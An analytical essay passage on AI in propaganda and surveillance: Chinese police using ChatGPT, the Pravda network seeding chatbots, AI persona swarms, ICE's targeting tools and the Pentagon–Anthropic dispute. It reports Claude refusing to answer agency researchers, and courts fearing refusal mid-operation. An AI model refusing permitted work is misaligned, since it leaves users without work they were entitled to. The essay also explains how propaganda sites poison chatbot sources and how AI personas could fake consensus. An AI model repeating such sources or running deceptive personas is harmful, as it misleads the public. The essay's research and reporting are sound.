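The February report also describes attempts to suppress critics, which had little to do with persuading the public. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked the model to polish internal reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party. The reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. According to the reports, staff had spread a false death notice for the dissident Jie Lijian in one operation, and in another had filed thousands of complaints to get X to restrict the account of a critic called Hui Bo.

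Officials may exaggerate their own success, but some of the claims fit other evidence. Voice of America had reported the false death notices in 2023, and Hui's account was restricted when OpenAI checked it in November 2025, though the company could not confirm why.

Views and likes are a poor measure of such operations because a threatening message has one intended reader and works if that person stops speaking. The Stasi's *Zersetzung* also aimed to silence individuals, and it too used rumours to isolate them. Fake accounts and AI-written text make the method cheaper and let the police use it on people abroad. OpenAI's evidence documents activity but does not establish how many of the targets fell silent.

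Some users wanted help with surveillance itself. One, in a group whose language suggested links to China's public security system, asked ChatGPT to design software that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send warnings. The model gave general advice on storing and managing data, but not on collecting it. OpenAI also describes an earlier case in which Chinese government entities sought help with a proposal for tracking the travel of people classed as high-risk and Uyghur-related. These requests are evidence of what officials wanted, but they do not show that anyone built the systems or that the systems would have needed ChatGPT.

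### The Pravda network and what chatbots repeat

A campaign that can't attract readers may still reach people if a chatbot repeats its claims. The Pravda network consists of well over a hundred websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites are awkward to use and get few visitors, the group suggested that they might be intended for the software that collects text for language models.

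The articles can reach a chatbot's answers in two ways. A company may include them in a model's training data, as has happened with Chinese state media, or the chatbot may find them when it searches the web. The web route is quicker, because an article can appear in an answer soon after publication.

Researchers disagree about how often this works. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false claims the network had spread, and a third of the answers repeated the claim. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to the network's sites, often with a warning. They concluded that chatbots use these sites mainly when few better sources cover a subject.

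Part of the gap arises because NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if it were true, and as someone trying to spread it would. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 5 per cent of its answers to neutral questions, 30 per cent to the second kind and 65 per cent to the third. The average is a third, but someone who asks neutrally would get a false answer only one time in twenty. NewsGuard's result is more relevant to people who already half believe a rumour or want help spreading it.

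Both studies measure what a chatbot would tell someone who asked about these subjects, but not how many people ask (reach) or whether they believe the answer.

Developers can remove some propaganda from the training data before they train a model. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built for 34 European languages. Its developers blocked known propaganda sites but still found hostile material in the Russian text. They then removed whole groups of documents whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which made up about 5 per cent of the Russian documents. A filter based on subject would also discard what independent Russian journalists wrote about the war, and it would not stop the finished chatbot from picking up propaganda when it searches the web.

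### Coordinated AI personas and the sceptics

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect states and others to run "swarms" of AI agents, each with its own identity and a memory of past conversations. The agents would share a goal but write differently, join real communities and adjust to how people reacted. The article circulated as a preprint before *Science* published it in January 2026. More than 20 researchers signed it, including the journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

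One concern about swarms of AI-controlled accounts is false consensus. A swarm can make it look as if everyone around a person already agrees, so it doesn't have to win an argument as a single chatbot does. In Kuran's model of revolutions, people speak out once they see enough others doing so. A government could therefore use fake supporters to convince its opponents that they are alone, and keep them quiet without changing what they believe.

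Schroeder and colleagues present this as an emerging threat whose outcome is not fixed. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which discusses Mali and Ethiopia, likewise calls swarms a plausible near-term development. It recommends that researchers first agree on how to recognise a swarm, using signs such as how long the accounts persist and how they divide tasks. Anthropic's 100 personas had some of these features, but nobody has measured how a working swarm affects opinion.

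Sceptics of these fears think demand, rather than supply, limits how far misinformation spreads. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in 2023 that there was already far more misinformation than anyone could read, and that most people pay little attention to it. In their view, those who do are a small group who seek it out, often because it fits what they already think. They argued that better writing adds little, because crude fakes also satisfy this group, and that personalised messages still have to reach the right person.

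Someone who reads only posts from accounts they follow will see none of a campaign's material if none of those accounts shares it, even if the campaign increases its output from 1,000 posts a day to 100,000. The evidence on real campaigns fits this well. The Internet Research Agency's posts went mainly to committed Republicans, and the same batch of Rybar comments did well or badly depending on who already followed the account.

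But the argument is weaker against swarms than against mass-produced articles. A persona that spends months being helpful in a group for local parents is meant to become an account that people follow. If that works, AI would supply the audience as well as the text. It might not work, because people are cautious with strangers and busy with the friends they already have, and the campaigns caught so far aren't enough to tell.

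The sceptics' case also depends on people having plenty else to read, and they have less under censorship. Ohlberg points out that Chinese agencies use censorship and paid commentators together at home but generally cannot censor discussions abroad.

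## AI surveillance in the United States, 2025–2026

The United States is a harder test of the 1984 argument than China because its courts can block the government's orders, its voters can remove the government, and its reporters can publish the government's internal manuals. Since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, federal agencies have used AI tools most visibly to find immigrants. In 2026, the Pentagon also fell out with one of its suppliers over whether a company may forbid the government to use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

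### How ICE finds people

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, uses an app called ELITE, made by Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments. According to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which draws on internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony, the app shows potential deportation targets on a map and opens a dossier on each one. The dossier includes a photograph, a date of birth and a "confidence score" from 0 to 100 for the person's current address. Particle.news' *Guide and Deposition Link ICE Raids to ELITE Targeting App* explains that officers can draw a shape on the map to select several targets at once.

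Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services. EFF, a digital-rights group, points out that this department includes Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. ICE may therefore have found patients through addresses they gave to get medical care. Joining records like this is part of the fourth step of the argument, state command, and requires no advanced AI.

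The AI that the government has acknowledged in ELITE does clerical work. The US Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory* explains that it extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants, which officers find slow to read. The department, which includes ICE, first presumed that the tool was "high-impact", a category that requires extra safeguards under federal rules, but later decided that it was not. That decision is easy to defend if the tool only copies addresses, but less so if those addresses help determine where officers carry out raids.

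The score suits raids on whole neighbourhoods, as an invented example shows. Suppose the app lists 50 people in a block of flats, each with an accurate address score of 60. Officers can expect 30 of them to live there, so the block is worth a visit. But any one person on the list has a two in five chance of not living there, and a high score for a building is not a reason to arrest whoever walks out of it. In a deposition about a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, an ICE officer said that agents used the app to find "target-rich" areas. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* argues that this practice strains the rules on warrants and probable cause, the reasonable grounds that police need for an arrest.

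ELITE locates people whom ICE already regards as possible targets. Its purpose is narrower than that of the policing platform in Xinjiang, which flagged people for using too much electricity. Officers also carry Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* reports that immigration officers have used it since May 2025 and mentions a documented misidentification.

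The State Department checks what foreigners write online. In June 2025 it began telling student visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. It has also revoked foreign students' visas over pro-Palestinian activism, under a programme known as "catch and revoke". *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026) says the programme uses technology similar to ELITE. But people did much of the work. At a trial in Boston in July 2025, a Homeland Security official testified that analysts had written reports on protesters whose names came largely from Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it accuses of hostility to Israel.

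### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

Many phone apps pass the phone's location to advertising companies, and brokers resell the records. ICE has bought access to Webloc, a tool that searches these records by area. The records identify each phone by an advertising number instead of its owner's name, but other datasets can supply the name.

Suppose a phone is at a building where 30 adults live every night, and on weekdays at a hospital that employs one in every 100 of the city's adults. There is about a 75 per cent chance that none of the owner's 29 neighbours works at the hospital. A commercial address list gives the residents' names, and a public register of nurses shows which of them is a nurse. The agency can now link a named person to everywhere the phone has been, including a demonstration on Saturday and a clinic on Tuesday. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found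 in 2013 that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in a set of 1.5 million people's phone records.

Detectives could always do this for one suspect, but software can do it for every phone in the city. A language model can also summarise what each owner writes online.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court considered the case of a robbery suspect whose phone company had given the FBI 127 days of his location records. It ruled 5–4 that the government generally needs a warrant to demand such records. The ruling did not deal with data that anyone can buy. In 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for purchased data.

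A report for the Director of National Intelligence, declassified in 2023, concluded that commercial data now includes, for nearly everyone, the kind of sensitive information that agencies could once get only by targeting a person. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it. Montana passed a law against such purchases in 2025, but its law does not bind federal agencies.

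### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The gap in the law became important in a dispute over Claude, Anthropic's language model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked for a new term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

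Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that AI had changed what surveillance of Americans could do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and called such surveillance illegal (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

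One part of the Pentagon had already told the Senate that it could buy location data without a warrant. A promise to obey the law would not stop it from running that data through a language model, but Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance might, so the ban could restrict the Pentagon more than existing law did.

The Pentagon's best argument was that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses AI. Its negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting in December 2025 to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. A commander might not have time to argue with a supplier. MeriTalk reported that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche later said operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, by Thayer (2026) of the America First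 Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

The argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. But on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential to it.

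Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Over 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said that the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance. After criticism, it published added wording that prohibits intentional surveillance of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. As written, this addresses the purchase of data more directly than *Carpenter* does, but its effect depends largely on how "intentional" is interpreted and who checks compliance. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater"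 in a leaked internal memo.

Anthropic's restriction was also weaker than the dispute suggests, because the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block uses that its terms prohibited. If officials had secretly broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

### Why two courts disagreed

The government used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company challenged each in a different court.

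| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose sabotage or interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main cause of the exclusion, in the court's view | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
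| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, but by the time of the ruling it no longer claimed that the company could access a model once it was in use. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

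The appeals court was more willing to trust the Pentagon's judgement. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse a task during an operation and that people might die as a result. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at another agency. Lin had noted that the agency in that incident was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to solve the problem. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

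The two laws are worded differently, so a company without hostile motives could be a risk under one and not the other, but this does not explain why the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis critical of the appeals court, warns that contractors may now fear being blacklisted just for criticising the government. Neither ruling settled whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyse purchased data about Americans.

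On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

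Going into December 2026, the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic from its contracts. Lin's injunction still blocked the wider measures, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still a risk because it would not let the military use Claude for battlefield management or weapons development. That complaint is broader than the one in Lin's ruling, which found that only two restrictions remained in dispute.

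### Do people read less when they feel watched?

Surveillance can affect people no official contacts. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting vast numbers of phone and internet records. This let researchers compare what people read and searched for before and after the news.

Jonathon Penney published the best-known study in 2016. He chose 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, using a list of keywords that Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and tracked their monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by 20 to 30 per cent after the revelations, depending on how one calculates the drop, and kept falling. Groups of less sensitive articles showed no similar change.

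The study has weaknesses. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have made interest in terrorism unusually high just before Snowden's disclosures. The page-view data also left out visits to Wikipedia's mobile site while many readers were switching to phones, though this would distort the result only if readers of the terrorism articles switched faster than others. The study covered so few articles that one news story could visibly affect the result, and Penney had to exclude the article on Hamas because fighting in Gaza had increased its traffic.

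Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches, eventually covering the United States and 40 of its main trading partners. They asked people to rate how likely each search term was to embarrass someone or get them into trouble. Searches for sensitive terms, including some about health, fell by a few per cent after June 2013. Google publishes only an index of relative popularity, so the researchers could not count searches or follow individuals. Some people may also have switched to other search engines, which would leave them as well informed as before.

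An experiment can rule out coincidences of timing, and Elizabeth Stoycheff reported one in 2016 with 255 American participants. Some of them read a reminder that the government monitors online activity. Among participants who thought surveillance was justified, those who believed they were in the minority were less willing to give their opinion on Facebook if they had read the reminder. The sample was small, and the study measured only what people said they would do.

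At the Boston trial in 2025, foreign academics testified that they had stopped writing, travelling or attending protests because they feared deportation. Judge William Young ruled that September that the government's policy had violated the First Amendment by deterring lawful speech. The witnesses were not a random sample, but they described changes they had already made at some personal loss. They were also reacting to arrests they had seen in the news, so their testimony shows the effect of punishment more than of monitoring. All of this evidence concerns behaviour, such as avoiding reading about al-Qaeda, and does not show that anyone's opinion of the government changed.

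### The case for surveillance

The strongest public argument for surveillance is that it prevents crime. In 2019, Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of research on security cameras and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in places with cameras compared with similar places without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. The reduction is worthwhile, but it came from cameras at known trouble spots, so it provides little evidence about whether collecting everyone's records prevents crime.

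Mass collection has a weaker record. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) recalls that when the NSA had to justify its programme to Congress, it could point only to an $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. Ball, who worked on the Snowden stories for the *Guardian*, argues that the NSA could not analyse everything it collected and that AI removes that obstacle. If so, a modern programme might succeed where the old one failed, but its supporters have yet to show that it would.

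Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, told financial analysts in September 2024 that constant recording and reporting would keep citizens on their "best behavior". TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison* presents this as a warning, but he more likely meant it as a promise, since he was describing technology that Oracle hoped to sell.

Ellison also said that cameras would make the police behave better. Researchers tested this in Washington, D.C., by randomly assigning body cameras among more than 2,000 officers, and found no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints. Officers may have got used to the cameras, or may have thought that nobody would watch the recordings. AI could change that by reviewing all of them. But citizens who believed that every recording was reviewed might avoid lawful acts that look suspicious, as Wikipedia's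 readers seem to have done.

Palantir argues that its software restrains officials because it logs what each user does. A log can expose an officer who looks up a former girlfriend, if someone independent reads it. In 2025, reporters used search logs from Flock, a company whose cameras read number plates, to show that local police were running searches for ICE. A log is much less useful against a policy set at the top, because it will show only that officers followed instructions.

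Sania and colleagues compare six systems, including Flock, and find that human oversight fails when users do not follow the rules. They also argue that a system split among many bodies can be as dangerous as a centralised one, because nobody takes responsibility for it. For example, a local police force may own the cameras while a federal agency gets the results.

### Documented use and possible use

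The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns and litigates for constitutional rights, makes the opposite case. Gideon Epstein, who works for its Massachusetts branch, argues that with automation, the government is no longer limited by how many people it employs. He says a presidential memorandum of September 2025 directs the Justice Department to investigate activists and civil society groups, particularly on the left, and he argues that the government can use databases built for immigration enforcement to pursue them. He accepts that some of the tools have valid uses in policing with proper safeguards.

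That concern is reasonable, but a government that has the means to do something has not necessarily done it. The evidence for the main claims varies:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| ICE uses address scores to choose areas for raids | A user guide and sworn testimony |
| AI reads criminal records and warrants for ICE | Homeland Security's own inventory |
| Federal agencies buy location data | Contracts and official reports |
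| Software flags criticism of Trump as suspicious | An allegation by Epstein |
| The Pentagon wants AI for mass surveillance of Americans | Anthropic feared it; the Pentagon denies it |
| AI personas infiltrate protest groups before mass arrests | A scenario imagined by Ball |

In Ball's scenario, the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that spend months earning the trust of protest organisers. It matches the organisers' usernames to purchased data and loads their faces into recognition systems before the protest begins. He calls this a "near-future hypothetical", but says all the technology already exists and only policy and budgets prevent it.

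Combining the parts is harder than that suggests, because the errors compound. Suppose such a system has to find a group's organisers, match their accounts to names, find the right photographs and recognise them in a crowd. If each step is right 90 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all four will be right for only about 66 per cent of the people on the list. Police who acted on the results would arrest the wrong person about one time in three. American courts would probably release many of those wrongly arrested, a protection that detainees in Xinjiang did not have, but the protest would be over by then.
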